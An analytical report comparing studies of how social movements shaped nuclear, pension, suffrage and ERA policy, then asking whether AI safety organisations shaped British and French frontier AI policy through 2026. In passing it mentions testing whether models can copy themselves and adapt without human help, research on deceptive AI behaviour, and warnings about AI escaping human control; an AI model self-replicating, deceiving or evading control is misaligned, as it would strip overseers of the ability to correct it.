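For decades, social scientists have compared countries and US states to judge the influence of earlier movements. The best-known studies cover opponents of nuclear power, American campaigners for old-age pensions, and both sides of the fight over women's rights in the United States. Most conclude that a movement's effect depends on political conditions, especially whether some people in power already agree with it. They disagree about how much a movement's size matters, and several found that it made no difference.

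### Nuclear power in four countries, then eighteen

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four were rich democracies, and at first much the same alliance of industry and officials promoted nuclear power in each. Kitschelt attributed the different outcomes to political institutions, particularly how open they were to new demands and how effectively the government could carry out its policies. The French state was closed and effective, and continued with nuclear power despite large protests. Sweden was open and effective, the United States open but less effective, and West Germany closed and less effective. Sweden and West Germany retreated from a full long-term commitment to nuclear power.

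Kitschelt classified countries by two yes-or-no traits, which give four combinations, and had one country for each combination. An explanation based on those traits could therefore have fitted almost any set of outcomes.

Kitschelt considered the rival explanation that governments protect nuclear power where the country lacks a strong energy industry of its own. That would explain why France was firmer than the United States. Kitschelt rejected it because West Germany and Sweden also had comparatively weak energy industries but backed away from nuclear power. A weak energy industry was therefore not enough to produce the French policy. But, as in Mill's objection about combined causes, that policy may still have required both a weak industry and a closed, effective state. Having a nuclear industry may also have mattered, since countries without one were more responsive to critics, according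 to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*.

A larger comparison, Kolb's draft paper *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, only partly supports Kitschelt. It covered 18 rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Kolb measured the share of each country's intended reactors that opponents might have prevented, counting those cancelled or closed for reasons that were not purely technical or economic. This is a better measure than the amount of nuclear power a country has. Nuclear plants supplied 37 per cent of Swiss electricity and 12 per cent of Canadian, yet Kolb judged the Swiss movement far more successful because Switzerland gave up more of the reactors it had planned.

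Kolb scored each anti-nuclear movement from zero to four on local resistance and on mass mobilisation. Across the 18 countries, the outcome had a statistically significant correlation with public hostility to nuclear power and with divisions among politicians, but not with the movement's strength or the openness of institutions. Opponents also did better in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where they only had to stop a nuclear programme from starting. When Kolb removed those four countries, institutional openness became significant but movement strength did not.

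Kitschelt's main finding therefore depends on which countries are in the sample and how one measures openness. Kolb's index, which includes federalism, referendums and judicial review, puts Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the relatively closed ones, the reverse of Kitschelt's classification.

France and Germany provide the clearest evidence that a strong anti-nuclear movement was not enough to change policy. The French movement was the first to flourish in Europe, and between 40,000 and 60,000 people joined a demonstration at Malville in 1977, but the government barely changed course. The German movement started later and was weaker at first, but it achieved more. Kolb attributes much of the difference to divided politicians and to the courts. German law let judges examine whether a plant was safe, while French opponents could challenge little beyond licensing procedure.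 Kitschelt thought people overestimated litigation, because no appeals court had permanently revoked a licence. But lawsuits delayed construction and made nuclear electricity more expensive, so counting court victories would miss much of their effect.

Another possible reason that strength predicts success so poorly is that a movement that wins quickly has little reason to grow. It can then look weak in the data because it was influential. In Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, for example, governments conceded early enough that opponents never resorted to disruptive protest.

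A serious weakness of Kolb's results is that the four countries that never started a nuclear programme were also smaller, more hostile to nuclear power and more politically divided over it, so simple correlations can't separate these explanations. Kolb thinks the movement probably caused some of the hostility and division, but accepts that only data over time could show this. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison of Western European countries, reached the compatible conclusion that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest was sufficient for anti-nuclear policy.

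### Pensions and women's suffrage in the American states

American states offer more cases, and they share a constitution and a party system. In the 1930s, millions of people were involved in the pension movement around the Townsend Plan, a proposal to pay older Americans $200 a month. In *Age for Leisure?*, Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005) used state-level data from the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main support for the elderly, and analysed a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions.

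The study tested a theory called political mediation, which holds that the same amount of mobilisation, or the same tactic, has different effects in different political settings. The results supported the theory, and the study controlled for public opinion, which many such studies leave out. Its design improves on Kitschelt's because each state appears in the data repeatedly and pension payments can be compared in dollars. Its weak point is probably the measure of public opinion, since regular national polling had begun only in the mid-1930s. This matters because a state whose voters wanted generous pensions would tend to have both a large pension movement and higher payments.

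*Social Movements and “Social Security”* (2023), a later study of the same movement, examined the ideas in pension legislation, such as its justifications and the categories of people it recognised. The movement's influence over benefits did not always extend to these ideas, and some of its actions backfired.

Research on women's suffrage suggests that a movement's effect also varies with the policy stage. In *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005) found that state suffrage movements got bills onto the agenda, but that differences in their tactics and organisation mattered less once legislators were voting. They attribute this to the stricter rules and more serious consequences of later stages, which leave movements short of resources and make legislators more cautious. McCammon, Campbell and colleagues also studied the suffrage movements, which won significant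 voting rights in 29 states before the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920. In *How Movements Win*, they stressed changes in women's position in society, and Kolb lists their work among studies that found no effect of movement strength.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

The Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) would have added a guarantee of equal rights regardless of sex to the US Constitution. Congress sent it to the states in March 1972, and 35 of the 38 states required had ratified it before the 1982 deadline. The states are unusually easy to compare on the ERA because every legislature considered the same text.

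Soule and Olzak (2004) examined how quickly states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. They measured organised activity for and against it, partly by counting newsletters from state chapters of the National Organization for Women, and used state-level polls to measure public opinion. They concluded that the effects of organisations depended on political conditions, including the makeup of the legislature. The American Association of University Women was more effective in legislatures with more Democrats, and opponents were more effective in those with more Republicans.

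This work treats ratification as final, which is a weakness because five states ratified and later voted to rescind. Lerma (2015), in *The Equal Rights Amendment and the Case of the Rescinding States*, objects that Soule and Olzak in effect counted these states as successes. Lerma also says that the two researchers ignored changes in opinion within states, but this appears to be wrong, because a later researcher obtained state-level approval ratings from Soule and reused them.

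In *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?*, Strickland (2025) found that lobbying had almost no effect on the amendment's outcome. Strickland matched lists of registered lobbyists from 374 legislative sessions to 6,952 votes on the amendment in 25 states between 1973 and 1982, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. Lobbying had no detectable association with Democrats' votes. Among Republicans, each additional lobbyist for the amendment was associated with about 5 per cent higher odds of a vote in favour, and each additional opposing lobbyist with 1.7 per cent lower odds.

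Strickland then used the model to estimate how legislators would have voted without the lobbyists. Opposing lobbyists might have changed 43 votes and supporting ones 22, too few to alter the result in any state. Even the figure of 43 is doubtful, because all of those votes were in Florida, and the pattern among Republicans disappeared or reversed when Strickland analysed Southern states separately.

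This is good evidence that registered lobbyists did not decide the amendment's fate, but weaker evidence about the wider movements. The lists leave out protests, advertising and people who never met legislators individually, including Phyllis Schlafly, the opponents' best-known leader. If Schlafly turned Republican voters against the amendment, a model that controls for public opinion would exclude part of her influence.

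The lobbyists also chose where to work. Thirty states approved the amendment within a year, before much lobbying had begun. In 1977 the main coalition of supporters listed the six remaining states it considered most likely to ratify, but none did by the deadline. In Florida, one of the six, more than 200 people registered to lobby on the amendment in each of two sessions. A simple comparison of states would therefore suggest that the amendment did worst where lobbying was heaviest. Organisations that work only where the outcome is uncertain can look ineffective even if they are not.

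### Which conditions does AI policy meet?

| What helped earlier studies | Example | Frontier AI policy by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many places making the decision | 18 countries; the American states | Met for introducing bills, but only three states have enacted frontier laws |
| Repeated observations of each place | 374 sessions over 14 years (Strickland) | Barely met, with only a few years of frontier bills |
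| The same proposal everywhere | The ERA | Not met, because texts differ between states |
| Earlier plans to measure change against | Intended reactors (Kolb) | Not met |
| Local records of organised activity | Lobbyist lists | Partly met in US states |
| Local measures of public opinion | State polling on the ERA | Missing from the main studies of state AI bills |

Differences between bills matter because sponsors adjust their bills to what they think will pass. Legislators may introduce a weak frontier AI bill in a hostile state and a strong one in a friendly state. Comparing how far the bills got could then make the two states look more alike than they are. State legislators voting on the Equal Rights Amendment couldn't change its text, so this problem hardly arose.

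The most important missing data is on public opinion, which is a likely confounder. Polls paid for by campaigners, such as Encode's in Utah, are a poor substitute. Kitschelt described how both sides of the nuclear debate picked the surveys that suited them and shaped the questions.

AI safety organisations also mostly lack the mass membership of the older movements. Two lobbyists from the Secure AI Project and Encode don't give a senator reason to fear losing votes the way an organised pension movement did. Strickland's study is therefore the closest parallel, and researchers could repeat it with today's lobbying registers and votes on frontier AI bills.

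A few votes on frontier bills could not reveal an effect as small as the one Strickland found. About 37 per cent of votes by white Republican men favoured the amendment. One more supporting lobbyist would raise that to about 38 per cent, and two more to about 39. But a lobbyist who explains an obscure technical bill may well have more influence than one of 200 arguing about a famous amendment.

The finding that effects depend on allies in office probably applies to AI as well, because advocates still need legislators to sponsor bills and vote for them. But it is easy to misuse the finding to explain any result. If a bill passes in California and fails in Utah, researchers can always say afterwards that conditions were right only in California, and then no result could count against the organisations' influence. Amenta and colleagues (2010) add that governments shape how movements organise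 as well as responding to them. For a fair test, researchers would therefore have to identify the allies before the organisations arrived and predict which bills would pass. That would be hard, since the Utah bill's Republican sponsor might have looked like a favourable condition until the White House opposed the bill.

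## Did AI safety organisations make British policy differ from French policy by early 2025?

Between 2023 and early 2025, the British government set up a well-funded body to test AI models for severe risks and held the first international summit on the subject. The French government's advisers thought such risks were exaggerated, and France shifted a later summit in the series towards investment. Britain also had a much stronger AI safety community. Safety organisations probably influenced what the new British body worked on. It is much less clear that they first got the British government interested, or that more of them in France would have changed French policy.

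### How large was the difference?

In early 2023 the British position was close to the one France took later. In March, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI regulation that put growth ahead of emerging risks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Ministers thought it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 24 April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Their announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said Britain would set a global standard for AI safety, but they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and AI for public services.

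The emphasis changed within eight weeks. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. According to its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the months before a global summit. In September ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk.

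Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries that attended, including France, the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. On the second day Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. It had no legal power to make companies cooperate.

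In March 2024, the generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had appointed published 25 recommendations, mostly about training, research and computing power. According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, the committee compared fears of AI to earlier fears of electricity and trains, and mainly feared falling behind the United States. It also strongly favoured open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, adds that the committee suspected that talk of extreme risks helped to justify rules that would protect dominant American companies.

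While the committee worked, the French government was also trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that France almost caused the whole Act to fail.

France had also agreed to host a later summit. A week after Bletchley, Matt Clifford, an investor who had represented Sunak in the preparations, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the future hosts had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit" (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). By mid-2024 France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and made security and safety one of five themes. At the summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Organisations presented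 their work on safety in hotels around Paris because the official programme had little room for it, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge existential risk researcher who wrote the commentary, admits he had expected better, so its tone is unsurprising, but it is specific about what happened.

The contrast between the summits exaggerates the difference in policy. The two governments held nearly the same position on binding rules. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate", weeks before the French fight over the AI Act peaked. France had to take a position on a binding law because it belonged to the EU, while Britain had left and had no such law to consider. French resistance to the rules is therefore poor evidence that France opposed regulation more than Britain did. The Labour government elected in July 2024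 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the Paris summit.

The other differences are also smaller than they look. In May 2024 France announced a national centre for evaluating AI, run jointly by the public computer science institute Inria and the standards laboratory LNE. France left "safety" out of its summit's title, but South Korea had already done the same for the interim summit it hosted that month, and had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. But in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa treats the refusal as a sign that Britain was moving away from safety and towards American priorities.

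Neither country had passed a frontier AI law of its own, so the difference left to explain is in official attention and institutions. Britain had a large testing institute and a prime minister who spoke publicly about extinction, while France had a new centre whose purpose was uncertain and advisers who dismissed catastrophic risks.

### Who was making the case for safety?

British researchers had been discussing catastrophic risks from AI since about 2012. By 2023 they had several organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, lists a December 2022 submission to an inquiry on the Integrated Review, Britain's security and foreign policy strategy. Three months later the government announced the taskforce in an update to that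 strategy. The timing suggests that the submission may have influenced the decision, but the list does not show what the think tank recommended about AI or whether any minister read the submission.

Staff at the same think tank and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wrote a briefing paper to inform the government's approach (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). It appeared in August, two months after the taskforce turned to safety, so it cannot have caused that change.

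The best evidence of access comes from the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published that September. In it, Hogarth named seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American safety organisation; Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist at the University of Montreal; and three national security officials. Two of the four main partnerships he announced were with safety organisations, ARC's evaluation team and the Center for AI Safety. The taskforce had hired researchers with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, DeepMind and Microsoft. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

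Critics documented some of the same connections. Byline Times (2023) reported that Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. Open Philanthropy's former executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was advising ARC by 2023. Christiano's role appears in both the hostile report and the official one, so we can be confident that he had access to the government. But his seat on the board doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision, and the government had chosen its direction before it announced the board.

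France's safety community seems to have been much smaller. Its one dedicated organisation, CeSIA, grew out of EffiSciences, a group that promotes research on problems such as catastrophic risks. The estimate of about 20 people dates from mid-2024, when CeSIA was new. By then Borne had chosen the committee, it had reported, and the fight over the AI Act had ended. Even fewer people may have been arguing for AI safety when those decisions were made.

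Opponents of strict AI rules were well placed to influence French policy. Mistral, a French company that wanted to become Europe's OpenAI, lobbied to remove the rules on general-purpose systems from the AI Act. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral, worked to loosen the same rules. He sat on the committee with Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Meta's Yann LeCun. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, later organised the Paris summit. According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, she was mainly concerned about bias, discrimination and concentrated power.

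### The case that the organisations mattered

Britain and France were both rich democracies with AI ambitions, and both wanted to lead on international governance. The French committee proposed a new world organisation for AI. ChatGPT became available in both countries at the same time, and both had influential people who doubted the risks. But Britain had an established safety community while France hardly had one, and only Britain took severe risks seriously.

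The timing is also consistent with safety organisations having influenced British policy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and Hogarth signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June Sunak told a technology conference that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that by October the prime minister was talking about humanity losing control to a superintelligence. Safety organisations had been making that argument for years, and it was not an obvious topic for a government looking for growth.

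The taskforce's work provides more direct evidence. When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher and less than five months to prepare for a summit on a technical subject. ARC's evaluation team was among the few groups outside AI companies that had tested whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, whose work covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, according to Hogarth (2023).

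Without these partners, the government would have had to depend more on the companies it wanted to check, or wait until it had trained its own staff. The taskforce could still have studied cyberattacks, since it had a security firm as a partner and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its board. But it would probably have produced less work on loss of control. This is good evidence that safety organisations affected the content of British policy.

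It is weaker evidence about safety organisations' presence in Britain, because ARC, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety are all American. The British government went abroad to find them, and the French government could have done the same. Part of Britain's apparently larger safety presence in late 2023 therefore resulted from the policy it is supposed to explain.

*Introduction to French AI Policy* suggests that French officials neglected severe risks mainly because hardly anyone had raised them. If so, officials should have become more receptive once people did. CeSIA was working to raise awareness among officials before the Paris summit, but the summit still gave little attention to safety. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because a new organisation with a few months to change a government's plans would probably have failed even if officials had been willing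 to listen.

### Britain's search for a role after Brexit

A prime minister might have chosen AI safety because Britain needed a subject to lead on. There is plenty of evidence for this motive, much of it from before ChatGPT. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended that Britain host a global summit on AI by the end of 2019. The committee thought the real risks were mundane and gave little weight to superintelligence, so the idea of a British summit did not depend on fear of extinction. The 2023 white paper opened with the freedom that leaving the EU had given Britain. In June 2023 Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

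Commentators at the time saw the summit this way. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, called it an attempt at global leadership. The New Statesman described a plan to attract AI companies with light regulation at home while leading the world on rules. A focus on safety suited that plan because a summit and a testing institute cost relatively little and required no new law.

Britain's search for an international role explains why it held a summit better than it explains why the summit was about catastrophic risk. France also wanted international leadership, and Macron had long argued for a European "third way" between the United States and China, but the French government pursued it by promoting openness and innovation. Britain could have chosen AI in medicine, or the ethical questions that had interested the Lords. Something else must have made catastrophic risk seem a promising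 subject. Safety organisations may have done this, or the heads of AI companies.

### Google DeepMind and the company leaders

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, went to Downing Street on 24 May 2023 with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed safe development and how to govern the technology. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, they also discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. If so, the companies proposed the summit, the best-known part of British policy, less than three weeks before Sunak announced that they had agreed to give his government early access to their models.

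The company also had links to Sunak's adviser. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, reports that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First. Like Christiano's connection to Open Philanthropy, this shows access, and anyone who finds one connection persuasive as proof of influence should give the other equal weight.

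DeepMind's location alone explains little about that spring, since the other two companies were Californian and their leaders easily got a meeting. Google DeepMind also had a research centre in Paris. The companies did not simply write the policy, either. TIME reports that the British government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials later conceded privately that the request had been a mistake, but a government doing only what the companies wanted would not have made it.

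The views of the people running the leading AI companies may matter more than where the companies were. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the extinction statement, whereas Arthur Mensch of Mistral was a sceptic. If each government had listened mainly to its country's most important AI company, the British government would have worried about catastrophic risk and the French government would have dismissed it, even if neither country had any safety organisations. This explanation is hard to separate from the influence of safety organisations because DeepMind's progress was one reason British researchers began worrying about catastrophic risks. DeepMind may therefore have shaped both the safety community and the policy.

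### The views of a few advisers

Sunak, Clifford and Hogarth made or guided most of the important British decisions, and none of them worked for a safety organisation. Hogarth had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018 and had publicly warned against a race to build machines that match human abilities. Clifford told MPs that AI was "not a doom and gloom story". He justified the summit on the grounds that companies were expected to spend 10 to 100 times as much on their 2024 models as on GPT-4, and that even the developers could not predict what those models would do. *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025) traces some of his interest to the summer of 2022, when the American investor Reid Hoffman offered to show him "something cool" after a board meeting.

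Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, comes closest to belonging to the safety community. But counting sympathetic officials as part of the safety community's presence would make the hypothesis true by definition. His appointment is better treated as evidence that a sympathetic outsider mattered, which leaves open why Sunak chose him.

Individuals mattered in France too. Bouverot oversaw both the dismissive report and the summit that followed, and different chairs might have produced a different report. Not all French scientists agreed with LeCun. Pouget thought that public and expert opinion in France favoured caution, which suggests that Borne could have found worried experts if she had wanted them. The committee's membership may therefore reflect what the government already preferred.

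### Mistral and French industrial policy

The best explanation of French behaviour that does not involve safety organisations is that France was protecting its own AI industry. Mistral released open-source models, and investors had recently valued it at $2 billion. Binding rules for foundation models would have applied directly to Mistral's business. Cédric O was an investor in the company, a committee member and a campaigner against the rules, which is about the clearest link between a company and a policy in either country.

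Lobbying by Mistral cannot be the whole explanation, because French policy was older than the company, which was founded in 2023. Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, and French governments had supported open-source software for about a decade as a way to depend less on American companies. Mistral benefited from the existing policy and probably made the government defend it harder.

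Clifford invited Mistral to Bletchley as a voice for open source, and it joined eight other developers in agreeing to let governments test new models for extreme risks before release. A company can accept voluntary tests and still oppose binding rules, which was roughly the British government's position as well. The wish to protect Mistral therefore explains the French stance on the AI Act better than it explains why the French committee played down catastrophic risk. French suspicion of American dominance seems at least as important in explaining the committee's view.

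Even 200 safety advocates in France, instead of 20, would have faced a former minister, a promising national company and a long-standing industrial policy. Britain's safety organisations had no comparable opponent in 2023, because the country's leading AI company shared their stated concern. We can therefore learn little from the British experience about how those organisations would have done in France.

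### Were officials persuaded, or did they go looking?

The table lists the British contacts for which there is some evidence of who acted first, officials or outsiders.

| Date | Contact | Who acted first |
|---|---|---|
| Probably before 2023 | An adviser's team in Downing Street talks regularly to AI researchers (Phillips) | Officials, it seems |
| December 2022 | A think tank submits evidence to an inquiry on security strategy (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | Safety organisation |
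| April 2023 | The technology secretary recruits a frontier AI researcher (UK government) | Minister |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets three company leaders (TIME; *From Turing to Tomorrow*) | Disputed |
| September 2023 | The taskforce announces safety organisations as partners and invites others to apply (UK government) | Officials |

The first row comes from *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023). Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, brought James Phillips into Downing Street as one of his unconventional recruits. Phillips's team often spoke to researchers working on advanced AI and became alarmed, because people at technology companies thought they were closer to superintelligence than they admitted in public. In June 2023 Phillips co-wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for the former politicians Tony Blair and William Hague. It proposed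 a national laboratory to test and control advanced AI, similar to the later institute. Officials seem to have started the conversations with researchers and then been persuaded by what they heard, mostly from people inside the companies.

The April recruit was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused a PhD to join the department after Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts. Donelan therefore wanted an expert on frontier AI around the time the government was still presenting the taskforce mainly as a way to spread the technology. Chloe Smith, Donelan's temporary replacement, also invited AI leaders to Downing Street to ask how Britain could lead in tackling the risks, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*.

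Accounts of the May meeting conflict. TIME, citing two people with knowledge of it, says Sunak surprised the company leaders by raising the risks himself and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. In the other account, the leaders made the case for a British summit. Both could be partly right, since Sunak may have raised the risks and the leaders may have encouraged a plan he already had.

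The dates in TIME's account also conflict. According to TIME, Sunak asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two memories. A prime minister questioning company leaders about a safety organisation's statement would be nearly conclusive evidence of that organisation's influence, but this story is too uncertain to count as such evidence.

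Most of this evidence suggests that British officials sought out people who understood the risks, and that the safety organisations influenced the work more than the decision to begin it. They may also have influenced officials indirectly, by persuading company leaders and researchers over the previous decade. But those people could have influenced any government they met, so comparing local safety communities cannot measure this indirect influence.

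### What the pair supports on its own

With only two countries, coincidence is difficult to rule out. If safety organisations made no difference and just one country was going to take up AI safety, there would still have been an even chance that it was the country with more of these organisations.

The comparison with France suggests that ChatGPT and a desire for international leadership were not enough to produce a safety institute like Britain's, because France had both. Britain differed from France in having a larger safety community, a leading AI company that took extreme risks seriously and a prime minister looking for a role outside the EU. The comparison does little to show which of these mattered, because each predicts the difference about equally well and they may have worked only in combination.

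Judging by how the decisions were made, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce without safety organisations, because ministers had funded one for other reasons. It would quite possibly have held a summit too, because company leaders and earlier politicians had suggested one. The taskforce and summit would probably have paid less attention to loss of control, and the institute would have taken longer to develop its tests. Britain might have had no safety institute at all, but there is little evidence for that.

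The comparison supports even weaker conclusions about France. The small size of its safety community may have made it easier for the government to dismiss catastrophic risks, but French industrial policy would have given it reasons to do so anyway. A better test would be a French government that faced a much larger safety community but had the same interest in Mistral.

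## What do the later changes in Britain and France show?

Comparing each country with its own past removes one weakness of comparing the two with each other, because lasting features, such as France's suspicion of American technology, can't easily explain why policy changed from one year to the next. A safety presence that stayed the same size can't easily explain a change either. Between February 2025 and December 2026, the British government tested more and more AI models but never introduced the frontier AI bill it had promised. In France, President Macron went from hosting a summit about investment to asking AI companies to promise that they could shut their models down. The British record is good evidence that a large safety presence is not enough to produce a law. Events in 2026 probably explain more of the French shift than French safety organisations do, though the evidence is weaker.

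### The British institute after its change of name

In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, and ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa argues that the institute then narrowed its work to security risks. In its public materials, the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes.

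This mattered to people who study bias and discrimination, but it shows little about frontier AI policy, which concerns severe risks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

The institute's testing also expanded. It had tested 16 models by January 2025, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts the later total at more than 30. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, the institute was the only non-American body with access, and it published an evaluation within a week. The institute does not seem to have been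 short of money, since Rachovitsa still described it after the renaming as the only well-resourced institute of its kind.

The institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about their concerns on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In that part, the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew whether AI could eventually do this without people. An institute concerned only with hackers and terrorists would have had little reason to write this, so Rachovitsa's description now looks too narrow.

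### The bill that never came

The King's Speech, which lists a British government's planned laws, promised in July 2024 to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on AI, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, published that day. This was weaker than announcing a bill. A year later, City AM found that ministers had not published a consultation. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) explains that the government had chosen to deal with AI within reforms of particular sectors.

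Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year and took more interest. At the Labour conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought this overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but the law does not ban developing the model.

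Britain came closest to legislation on 12 October, when ministers said they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents, but left the details for later (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right to examine a model or a power to halt its deployment.

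On 30 November Burnham urged other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). This position is strong, but it is still official attention, the stage Britain had reached in 2023.

### Why did a large safety presence not produce a law?

Conditions in Britain were very favourable for lobbying. The governing party had promised a law in its manifesto, the technology secretary spoke of catastrophe, and a respected public institute kept finding dangerous flaws in new models. There is also no sign that Britain's safety community shrank. If the presence of safety organisations were enough to turn official attention into a bill, Britain should have produced one.

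Britain may not have passed a bill because ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, which is also how Rachovitsa reads the institute's new name. Britain did sign France's next declaration, in November 2026, although the United States did not. But signing a declaration would strain relations much less than imposing duties on American companies, so the wish to avoid a quarrel could still explain the missing bill.

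Jurisdiction was another difficulty. The MPs' committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's legal reach. Parliament could still regulate models that companies offer in Britain, so this is more a reason to hesitate than an obstacle.

The institute's success may also have made a law seem less urgent. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all agreed to share models with it before deployment, and a minister who already has access has less reason to push for a legal right to it. If so, the safety organisations that helped the institute get started may have made legislation less likely. This is speculative. The committee pointed out that relying on goodwill is flawed because a company can withhold its next model or ignore what the testers find.

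Safety organisations may have had a delayed influence through the institute, since it now advises the prime minister directly. But the dates limit how much the institute's letter can explain, because Burnham announced his G20 plan at least seven weeks before he received the letter. The same applies to the MPs' report, although Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said the prime minister had picked up many of its principles.

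### France from INESIA to the defence council

France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in 2025, so the incidents of 2026 cannot explain that decision. International cooperation is a more plausible explanation, because France had been a founding member of the network of safety institutes launched in 2024, according to CEPA. According to Rachovitsa, INESIA had far fewer resources than the British institute.

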